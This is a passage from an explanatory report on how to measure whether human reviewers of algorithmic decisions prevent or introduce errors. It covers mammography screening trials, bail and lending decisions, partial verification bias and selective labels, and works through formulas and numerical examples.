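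MASAI's arms differed in both the use of AI and the number of human readers, so the trial doesn't measure what human review adds. In the AI arm, only exams that the software scored 10 out of 10 got a second reader, and the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Measuring the second reader's effect would require comparing AI plus one reader with AI plus two, while measuring the effect of all human review would require an arm in which the AI decided alone.

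### What follow-up gets wrong

Successful treatment can prevent the event that would have shown that a decision was right. Suppose an algorithm would send 100 patients home and a nurse keeps them in hospital. Without care, 30 of them would have become seriously ill, but treatment prevents this in 20 of them. Follow-up shows only 10 seriously ill patients, so the nurse appears to have prevented 10 errors and introduced 90, when she actually prevented 30 and introduced 70. Cancer screening largely avoids this problem because a biopsy confirms the disease before treatment begins.

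Many registers record only a *proxy*, an event that stands in for the one that matters. Courts want to know whether a released defendant commits a crime, but their records show only whether the police arrested him. Suppose judges release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 200 in each commit a new crime. If the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the records show 100 wrong releases in the first and 50 in the second, although the judges did equally well. Arrests of innocent people also cause correct releases to be counted as errors. A proxy can also favour the algorithm, because one trained on arrest records may predict arrests better than a judge who is trying to predict crime. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because the court itself records them.

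Judging decisions by later outcomes can also count bad luck as error. If a lender approves 1,000 loans that each have a 3% risk of default, and the interest more than covers that risk, every approval is sensible. About 30 borrowers will still default, and each default will be counted as an error. Similarly, ecancer cites estimates that only 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. By that estimate, readers could have caught only about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard arm.

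In a randomised trial, bad luck affects both arms about equally, so it doesn't bias the difference between them. But it makes the capture rate too low, because the total includes errors that no reviewer could have caught. Experts can help identify these errors by going back to the original file. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The radiologists sorted the cancers into true negatives, minimal signs and false negatives (cancers that readers should have caught).

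By the time follow-up ends, the algorithm may have changed. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara on mammograms taken between April 2021 and December 2022. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, before the trial's final results came out in January 2026. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 Norwegian exams in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of*. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. For interval cancers the shares were almost equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%, but with the new version 23 of the 200 cancers moved up to the top score and 24 moved down from it.

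In a programme that followed MASAI's procedure, the update would therefore change which women get a second reader. Larsen and colleagues reran old cases through a new version. This immediately gives the new version's provisional decisions on cases whose outcomes are already known, but it doesn't show how reviewers would respond to those decisions.

### When events and experts disagree

Long follow-up can help show whether reviewers were right to ignore an algorithm's warning. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening*, looked for Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed among the riskiest 5% but that both original readers had called normal. They kept only women who remained free of cancer through two more rounds of screening, up to six years. The readers were right about these women by any reasonable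 standard. The study can't show how often such decisions are right, because it left out women who did develop cancer. A programme would have to follow every high-scoring exam that its readers called normal to find that out.

Two experienced radiologists then re-examined 120 of these mammograms, knowing that none of the women had cancer. They called 93% normal when they could compare them with earlier mammograms. Without the earlier mammograms, they called only 58% normal and nearly all the rest "probably benign". In Norway, a case goes to a consensus meeting if even one reader gives it that rating. An expert panel that sees less than the original reviewer saw can therefore find fault with decisions that were right. Experts who judge whether a decision was reasonable should get the same file as the original reviewer, and shouldn't know how the case turned out.

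The same group studied the opposite situation in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026). The study included 61 women whose cancer was found at screening and whose mammograms two and four years earlier had both received high scores from at least one of two AI models. In about 60% of the cases they scored highly four years before diagnosis, the models had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. But radiologists who knew about the cancer judged that 89% of those correctly marked mammograms showed nothing or only vague signs that wouldn't justify calling the woman back.

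Judged by later outcomes, the AI was right and the original readers missed these cancers, but experts would say the readers made a reasonable decision on what they could see. Neither standard shows whether further tests at the time would have found a cancer, which is what matters to the woman. Offering an MRI scan to a random sample of women with high scores would help answer that, but it would be costly because about 93% of exams in the top tenth of scores are not cancer cases.

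The choice of standard can greatly change how accurate a reviewer appears. In the London study, arbitration panels correctly cleared 2,307 healthy women whom the AI had flagged for recall. They also cleared 93 flagged women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. The original screening had found only 13 of those cancers, so the panels introduced 13 errors if only cancers found at that screening count, and 93 if later cancers count too.

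Even the longer follow-up doesn't show that the AI had found all 93. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. Calling those 36 women back might still have led to a diagnosis, but partly by luck.

### Choosing a standard and settling disputes

If the decision-maker had to predict an event, what later happened is usually the better standard. If she had to apply a rule to facts that already existed, a fresh decision by independent experts is better.

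| Decision | Suitable truth standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call a woman back after screening | Biopsy, then follow-up through a cancer registry | Some later cancers weren't visible on the day |
| Grant a loan | Repayment over a fixed period | Sensible loans sometimes default |
| Release a defendant | Court attendance, with rearrest as a rough guide to crime | Police miss many crimes |
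| Pay or refuse a benefit | Fresh decision under the rule, with verified facts | Facts may be missing, and experts may read the rule differently |
| Remove a video | Panel that applies the platform's rules | Panel members may share the same blind spots |

Follow-up is also harder when the decision itself hides the outcome, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Some decisions need both standards. An office that decides whether to investigate a report of child abuse has to follow the law and predict harm, so it could have experts judge the decision and separately track later injuries. If the two standards lead to different conclusions about its reviewers, the office should report both.

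When experts disagree because they lack facts, the office can often settle the case by interviewing the claimant or ordering another test. More facts won't settle a disagreement about what a rule means, so a court or tribunal has to decide. People appeal only some decisions, so the office could ask the tribunal to rule on a random sample of disputed cases.

According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, has internal experts check a random sample of draft decisions for errors the board itself defines, and also monitors what happens when veterans take its decisions to court. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied an earlier version of the internal check, in which staff lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of judges' drafts and told the judges about legal errors before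 the decisions went out. In nearly 600,000 cases, these reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the court reversed the board.

Judges rather than an algorithm wrote the drafts, but the random selection makes this a real test of an extra layer of review. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the check probably failed by design, because it also produced the board's official accuracy score, and meeting the target for that score conflicted with correcting errors. An institution should therefore compare its own experts' verdicts with a court's on the same cases before relying on those verdicts, and shouldn't reward the experts for finding few errors.

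Some cases will remain in dispute, and the office can show how much they matter. Suppose experts agree that 70 of the 178 overrides in the example with 10,000 cases prevented errors and 80 introduced them, but can't settle the other 28. Net prevented errors are then between −38 and +18. If nobody can narrow that range, the office doesn't know whether its reviewer prevents more errors than they introduce, and settling the 28 cases by majority vote would only hide that uncertainty.

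## Errors left unchecked because the reviewer passed the case

Once an office has chosen a truth standard, it has to decide which cases to apply it to. Many offices investigate the decisions their reviewers question but rarely recheck the ones their reviewers pass, so errors that reviewers miss usually go uncounted. Medical researchers use the term *partial verification* for checking the truth in only some cases, usually those that a test or a reviewer has flagged.

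### The reviewer as a diagnostic test

To measure a quick test's sensitivity, a doctor compares its results with those of a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy. In human review, the reviewer is like the test, and a wrong provisional decision is like the disease. The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions she flags, which equals the capture rate if the office corrects every error she flags.

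Doctors seldom order the reliable procedure for someone whose quick test was normal. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) give some reasons. A surgeon can't take tissue from a tumour that no scan has located, and some procedures are too dangerous for people who are probably healthy. But if researchers calculate the quick test's sensitivity only from the patients they verified, they leave out most of the sick people it missed and overestimate its sensitivity.

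Researchers have often failed to notice this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had bias of this kind that their authors had not recognised, and another of 112 studies in major journals, in which 54% had it. The problem persists in AI research. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid lumps, identifies it as the most frequent source of bias. It arose because laboratories generally had tissue only from lumps that surgeons had removed.

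Studies of human judgement can also miss errors in the cases a reviewer passed. American police forces train officers to recognise drug use from a person's behaviour and appearance. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, two of the three studies ran laboratory tests only on people the officers had judged to be on drugs. Those two studies can't be used to estimate how many drug users the officers missed.

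### Scaling up what an audit finds

Suppose an office's reviewers flag 500 of 10,000 provisional decisions as wrong. Investigators examine all 500 and confirm 300 errors. They also examine a random sample of 475 of the 9,500 passed cases and find 10 errors.

| | Cases | Investigated | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 475 | 10 | 200 |

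The investigators found 310 errors, of which the reviewers had flagged 300 and passed 10. The investigators examined only one in twenty of the passed cases, so each error they found there represents about 20. The reviewers therefore missed about 200 errors, and their capture rate is about 60% (300 ÷ 500). The raw figure is 97% (300 ÷ 310) because it leaves out errors in the passed cases that were not examined. If the office had investigated no passed cases, the raw figure would have been 100%, however careless the reviewers were.

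Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the formula, which in the terms of human review is

capture rate = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

where n₁ is the number of flagged cases, n₀ is the number of passed cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares that investigators found wrong in each group. Here that is (500 × 60%) ÷ (500 × 60% + 9,500 × 2.1%) = 60%.

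The raw figures also exaggerate how often reviewers flag correct decisions. Reviewers had flagged 200 (30%) of the 665 correct decisions that investigators examined, but only 2% of the roughly 9,500 correct decisions overall.

Arifin and Yusof apply the correction to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for suspected coronary artery disease. Doctors then examined the arteries directly in 30% of patients with an abnormal scan, but in only 3.5% of those with a normal one. Among the patients they examined, 200 had the disease and the scan had flagged 195 of them, a sensitivity of 97.5%. The correction lowered that estimate to 82%.

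### How much depends on ten cases

With c for the capture rate, n for the total number of cases, and s₁ and s₀ for the errors found among flagged and passed cases, Arifin and Yusof's 95% confidence interval is

c ± 1.96 × c(1 − c) × √[n ÷ (n₀n₁) + (1 − p₁) ÷ s₁ + (1 − p₀) ÷ s₀]

In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.098, and the interval runs from 45% to 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last term, which depends on the 10 errors among the passed cases. If the sample had happened to contain 5 errors instead of 10, the estimate would have been 75%, and with 15 it would have been 50%. The 300 confirmed errors among the flagged cases add almost nothing to the uncertainty, so an office that wants a more precise estimate should investigate more passed cases.

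The formula becomes unreliable when investigators find very few missed errors. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a cancer scan given to 500 patients. Of the 400 with normal results, 40 have a biopsy anyway. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 57% if 5 of those 40 have cancer, 77% if 2 do, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none do.

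A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the women verified after a normal result had the disease. A single case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. An audit of passed cases that finds no errors leaves similar uncertainty. If an office audits 475 of its 9,500 passed cases and finds no errors, there could easily still be up to about 60 among all 9,500. If reviewers caught 300 errors, the capture rate could then be as low as 83%.

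### Who chooses the passed cases

The correction assumes that the passed cases that investigators check are like the ones they don't, apart from differences the office has recorded and can adjust for. Selecting the cases to check at random makes this true on average.

The office can check more of its complicated cases as long as it records which cases are complicated. Suppose 1,500 of the passed cases are complicated and 8,000 are simple. Investigators check 300 complicated cases and find 24 errors, and check 200 simple ones and find 2. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimate of 120 + 80 = 200 missed errors. An analyst who pooled the two groups would estimate 494 missed errors and a capture rate of 38% instead of 60%.

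This adjustment is impossible if investigators don't record why they choose cases. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension by Zhou in which the analyst assumes how much more likely investigators are to pick a wrong decision than a right one. If they are twice as likely, perhaps because they look for files that seem odd, the 10 errors imply about 101 missed errors and a capture rate of 75%. If they are half as likely, perhaps because managers hand them tidy files, the estimates become about 392 missed errors and 43%.

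Arifin and Yusof also used a model in which the disease itself could influence which patients doctors examined. With this model, the heart scan's estimated sensitivity fell from 82% to 71%.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the unchecked cases can learn very little about the capture rate. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a calculation that counts all unverified people first as healthy and then as sick. In the example, 9,025 passed cases remain unchecked, so the capture rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all of them are wrong, to 97%, if all are correct. Naaktgeboren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plan for missing results before a study starts. One option is to verify a random sample of people with normal results, as a cervical cancer study did. An office can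 have a computer draw the sample so that neither reviewers nor managers can influence it.

### Weaker checks on passed cases

In *differential verification*, researchers verify everyone but use a weaker method for people whose test was normal. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for a broken elbow, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. The study's researchers planned to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone the others a week or so later to ask how they were. However, 181 patients who had passed the test got an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results and found that a normal result ruled out a fracture less reliably than the study had reported, falling below the 97% its researchers wanted.

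An office makes the same mistake if its investigators interview the claimant and her employer in flagged cases but only reread the file in passed ones. If rereading reveals half of the errors, investigators will find about 5 in the sample instead of 10, and the office will report a capture rate of 75% when the true figure is 60%. It should investigate both groups in the same way.

Even then, investigators sometimes get cases wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to allow for this when an AI model grades answers, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let h be the share of wrong decisions that investigators recognise as wrong, and f the share of right decisions that they mistakenly call wrong. Then

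true share of wrong decisions = (share called wrong − f) ÷ (h − f)

Because almost all passed cases are right, even a small value of f has a large effect on the estimate. If investigators recognise 90% of wrong decisions but also mark 1% of right ones as wrong, the reviewers missed about 118 errors instead of 200, and their capture rate is 74%. If investigators mark 2% of right decisions as wrong, nearly all of the 10 "errors" in the sample are their own mistakes, and the reviewers' capture rate is about 97%. A second investigator should therefore confirm each error found among the passed cases, which removes most false alarms but doesn't recover errors that the first investigator overlooked.

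An office could have an AI model check all 9,500 passed cases cheaply, but people would still need to check enough of the same cases to estimate h and f. Lee and colleagues' method includes the uncertainty from that smaller set in the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately. The corrected estimate's variance grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (h − f)², so the correction is of little use when the model is only slightly better than chance. A person has also already missed the errors among passed cases, so the model may recognise a smaller share of them than it would in an ordinary test.

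### When no check is reliable

*Latent class models* don't need a reliable standard. They treat the truth as unknown and estimate it from how several imperfect checks agree and disagree. Suppose three people each judge every case right or wrong. Their answers can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (the share of wrong decisions, plus each person's h and f), so it can usually be solved.

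The solution assumes that the three people's mistakes are unrelated, which can't be tested with only three people. If all three trust a false letter from an employer, the model counts their agreement as evidence that they are right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring shared mistakes can bias estimates of accuracy and of how common the condition is. Capture-recapture went wrong for the same reason with the Oslo mammogram readers, who overlooked many of the same cancers. Newer models allow for some shared mistakes, but the analyst has to know which checks share them.

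The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the algorithm. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that the accuracy of two tests in sequence depends on how closely their results are related among people with the same true condition. A caseworker who spots 90% of ineligible claims on her own may catch a far smaller share of those an algorithm has wrongly approved, because those claims may be the most convincing. An office therefore can't measure its reviewers' capture rate by testing them on ordinary cases.

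### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals also test decisions that reviewers have passed, but the people affected choose which ones to appeal, as they did with YouTube's removals, and they rarely appeal mistakes in their own favour.

Under Medicare Advantage, for example, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people, patients often need the insurer's approval before expensive treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

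Appeals reversed 9% of all refusals, and 88.5% of refusals never went to appeal. On these figures alone, appeals could have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98% of refusals if every one had been appealed, so it doesn't follow that four in five refusals were wrong.

A random sample gives a much narrower estimate. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, had experts review the case files for 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and won more than eight times in ten, so appeals reversed about 6% of refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals corrected only about half of the wrongful refusals. The true share may be lower, because some patients win by sending a document that was missing from the original request.

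The same confusion appears in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer used an AI model it knew had a 90% error rate to refuse care to elderly patients. According to the news site Healthcare Dive, the suit says that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, appeals have shown that about 0.18% of refusals were wrong. The model may be very inaccurate, but these figures can't establish that. OECD's *UnitedHealthcare Faulty AI Denial Lawsuit Advances in Federal Court* (2025) reports that a federal judge let parts of the case go ahead.

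The success rate also depends on how appeals work. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews every refusal that the insurer upholds, which may encourage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they receive, so outsiders often can't work out what share of all refusals was reversed.

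Appeals can still set an upper limit on the capture rate. If 15 people in the example win appeals because a passed decision was wrong, reviewers missed at least 15 errors, and the capture rate is at most 300 ÷ 315, or about 95%. Appeals can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for. The office can combine appeals with an audit by investigating every appealed case and drawing its random sample from the rest.

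### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An office can usually check passed cases more easily than a hospital can, because the office can reopen almost any file. Reopening a file takes investigators' time and may bother the claimant, but it carries none of the risks of surgery.

Unlike a scanner, reviewers may take more care if they know that somebody will audit the cases they pass. That is a good reason to audit, but the measured capture rate then applies to reviewers who expect an audit. The rate may fall if the office stops auditing.

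A more serious difference is that an override can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right, whereas a diagnosis seldom changes the disease before a doctor verifies it. In medicine, the unverified cases are mostly those the test passed, and checking more of them would supply the missing results. But when a judge jails a man whom an algorithm would have released, she has flagged the case, and no further checking can reveal what he would have done if released.

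## Cases whose outcome an override hides

A lender can check a reviewer's override against later outcomes only when she grants a loan that the algorithm would have refused. When she refuses one that the algorithm would have granted, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the problem of selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check his model only against the loans that the company's officers had approved.

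Suppose a lender's algorithm approves 10,000 applications in a year. Reviewers refuse 1,000 of these, and 450 of the other 9,000 borrowers default. The reviewers also approve 200 applicants whom the algorithm had refused, and 140 of them repay, so the lender can see that these approvals prevented 140 errors and introduced 60. Suppose also that 300 of the 1,000 people the reviewers refused would have defaulted. Those refusals prevented 300 errors and introduced 700, but the lender can't observe this because those people never received loans.

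The accuracy of the visible overrides is a poor guide to that of the hidden ones. In this example, reviewers were right in 70% of their approvals but only 30% of their refusals, perhaps because they are good at spotting hidden strengths but too nervous about hidden risks. Applying the 9,000 borrowers' 5% default rate to the refusals would also mislead, giving an estimate of 50 prevented errors. Reweighting can't correct for reasons for refusal that the file doesn't record.

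### Bounds that assume nothing

The lender can suppose first that all 1,000 refused applicants would have repaid, and then that all would have defaulted. The refusals prevented between 0 and 1,000 errors, so their net effect (errors prevented minus errors caused) is between −1,000 and +1,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow such a range in Dane County because their trial had a second arm. D'Amour shows that the range cannot be narrowed with only one set of records.

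Such a range is often too wide to use. When Angelova and colleagues calculated one from their bail records, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

Bounding the effect works better when hidden overrides are rare. If the lender's reviewers had refused only 50 of the 10,000, those refusals would have prevented a net of between −50 and 50 errors. The visible approvals prevented a net 80 errors, so all the overrides together would have prevented a net of between 30 and 130. The lender would know that review reduced errors without having to guess what any refused applicant would have done.

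### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Many offices give each case to whoever is free. Over a year, strict and lenient reviewers then get similar cases, and the outcomes that a strict reviewer hides are partly visible in the work of a lenient one. Suppose half of the lender's 10,000 applications went to each group:

| | Lenient reviewers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the algorithm approved | 5,000 | 5,000 |
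| Refusals | 200 | 800 |
| Loans | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Defaults | 275 | 175 |

If applications were assigned to reviewers at random, both halves included about the same number of applicants who would default if given a loan. The strict reviewers refused 600 more applicants and had 100 fewer defaults. Their additional refusals therefore prevented about 100 errors and introduced about 500.

The table also narrows the range for all 1,000 refusals. Between 275 and 475 people in the lenient half would default if given loans. The upper limit assumes that everyone refused in that half would default. The same limits apply to the strict half, so between 550 and 950 people would default in total. Of these, 450 got loans and defaulted, so the reviewers prevented between 100 and 500 defaults. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient decision-maker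 sets the tightest lower bound. A single reviewer who refuses almost nobody can therefore be very informative if she has handled enough cases.

*Contraction* uses the same variation to ask whether an algorithm could have chosen the additional refusals better. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). For the lender, it has three steps:

1. Start with the 4,800 loans that the lenient reviewers made, whose outcomes are all known.
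2. Remove the 600 that the algorithm scores as riskiest. This leaves 4,200 loans, as many as the strict reviewers made.
3. Compare the defaults. If 150 of the 600 defaulted, 125 defaults remain, compared with the strict reviewers' 175.

So the lender could have made just as many loans, with 50 fewer defaults, by keeping the lenient reviewers and tightening the algorithm's cutoff. Contraction requires outcomes only for loans that were made. But it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform alone, because the 4,800 loans already exclude the 200 people whom the lenient reviewers refused. In this example, half of those 200 would have defaulted, so excluding them improves the algorithm's results. Contraction also can't show what would happen if the lender approved more than 96% of the applications, which was the lenient reviewers' approval rate.

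Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court and divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The release rate was 82.9% in the most lenient group and 22.3 percentage points lower in the strictest.

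Compared with the most lenient group of judges, the stricter judges jailed a share of defendants that was 13.0 percentage points higher and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of additional people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%. The second most lenient group could have chosen all its additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but it chose only a third of them from that 12%.

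This comparison assumes that among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges were no safer than those released by strict judges. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at noticing danger that the records didn't show, the results would favour the algorithm too much. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. But the New York judges decided without seeing this algorithm, so the study compares their decisions with the algorithm's and doesn't measure what judges add when they review an algorithm's recommendations.

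### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation, in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and judges released 54% of those anyway. Judges also detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released. These detentions make up slightly more than half of all overrides, and the data can't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

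The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges with different release rates. Suppose that, among defendants the algorithm would release, judges who release 80% see 16% of those released miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%, or 14 of every 100 such defendants. A judge who releases 80 of the 100 sees about 13 miss court or get arrested again, so her 20 detentions prevent only about one such case.

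They repeated this at many risk-score cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because otherwise a judge who preferred to release more people would look worse at predicting risk.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, though allowing for chance, the share could be as low as 78%. An estimated 69% did worse than releasing people at random, but that share could be from about 41% to 97%.

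The published figures also allow a rough estimate for the hidden overrides alone. Of every 100 defendants the algorithm would have released, the judges released 88, and between 12 and 13 of those misbehaved. The extended line implies that about 14 of the full 100 would have misbehaved if released. So of the 12 people whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice, about one would have misbehaved, and probably no more than three, which means that most of these overrides introduced errors.

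The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did not override it more or less often than the others, and had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The main difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have:

- In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.
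- The weaker judges made too much of facts that predict little, such as an address in another state.
- After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct.

These differences were not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise). But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones a court should let override the algorithm.

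This is the best available evidence on hidden overrides, and its main result is robust. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the line didn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

This may not apply to other courts, though. These judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings lasted under five minutes, and the judges rarely asked questions. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might get more useful information. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often. If that helped people stay out of trouble, part of these judges' apparent skill at predicting misconduct came from preventing it.

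Extending a straight line through the lender's figures underestimates the number of errors prevented. The strict reviewers approved 84% of applications, and 4.2% of their borrowers defaulted. The lenient ones approved 96%, and 5.7% defaulted. Extending the line to 100% approval gives a default rate of about 6.25%, or 625 people. Subtracting the 450 who did default gives an estimate of 175 prevented errors, but the true number is 300. The estimate is too low because the few people whom even lenient reviewers refuse are much more likely to default than the trend suggests.

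### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

Some offices have only one reviewer, or give the hardest cases to the strictest. They can instead assume a limit on how much the hidden outcomes differ from the visible ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from a simple identity, which they apply to each kind of applicant separately:

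default rate if everyone got a loan = rate among approved applicants + share refused × δ

Here δ is the default rate that refused applicants would have had minus the rate among approved ones. For the lender, the true values give 5% + 10% × (30% − 5%) = 7.5%. The lender knows every term on the right side of the equation except δ. Setting δ to zero assumes that the file contains every reason that matters. Allowing δ to take any possible value gives the same bounds as making no assumptions.

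Between these extremes, an analyst might assume that refused applicants are one to three times as likely to default as approved applicants with similar files. The refusals would then have prevented 50 to 150 errors. That range is too low, because in this example the refused applicants are six times as likely to default.

Working backwards from the conclusion is often safer. The 1,000 refusals prevented more errors than they introduced only if over half of the refused applicants would have defaulted, ten times the rate among borrowers. The lender's staff may not know the true ratio, but they can probably judge whether a ratio of ten is believable.

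In sensitivity analyses of the kind Dorn and Guo use, the analyst considers how strongly a hidden reason affected the choice of cases. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this is hard to judge when people made the choices, and harder when several parties were involved, as when a bank makes an offer and the applicant then decides whether to accept it. A limit on the outcomes themselves is easier to discuss with people who know the business.

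They tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. If nothing important was missing from the files, the bank's credit score predicted default more accurately for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear.

More recent statistical methods still need an assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single estimate by assuming that the recorded facts explain whose outcome is missing. When a judge may have seen information that the records lack, it gets only a range.

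### Later events as a substitute

Sometimes a related event appears in the records regardless of what the reviewer decided. If an algorithm recommends testing a patient for a heart attack and the doctor disagrees, the hospital never gets the test result, but it may learn that the patient collapsed two weeks later. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used later health outcomes this way to study how doctors decide whom to test. Similarly, a lender can find out whether people it refused later defaulted on a credit card.

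According to Rambachan and colleagues, this requires the substitute to match the real outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones. Suppose the two records agree for 90% of the lender's borrowers, and 25% of the 1,000 refused applicants later default on other credit. Between 15% and 35% of them would then have defaulted on the loan, so the refusals prevented between 150 and 350 errors. But if many refused applicants can't get credit anywhere, they have no other debts to default on, and the lender will underestimate the risk it avoided.

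Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, used later events to check three models trained only on tested patients. The models read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors determine this need by catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, which is 50% for guessing.

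Among patients who had the examination, the models scored between 74% and 77%. For untested patients, Schubert and colleagues checked the models against serious heart problems in the next 30 days, and the models scored between 38% and 48%, worse than guessing.

The likely cause is the doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing. A doctor seldom orders an invasive test for someone with a normal ECG unless something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. A normal-looking ECG can therefore go with serious disease among tested patients, and a model will learn that pattern. Untested patients with a normal ECG usually don't have serious disease. Models trained only on kinds of heart attack visible on an ECG did much better with the untested patients, at 68% to 71%. A hospital that used one of the first three models to judge its doctors' decisions not to test could easily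 conclude that they had skipped the wrong patients.

Later events are still only proxies. Some missed heart attacks cause no serious problem within 30 days, some patients have problems for other reasons, and some patients the doctor sent home get treatment elsewhere and recover.

Where no later event reveals the outcome, experts can guess what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses for patients who have had a cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It scores predictions in the usual way where the outcome is certain, and against the experts' guesses where it isn't. Keeping the two groups of patients separate is sensible because experts may share the beliefs that led to the original decision.

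### Letting a few overridden decisions stand

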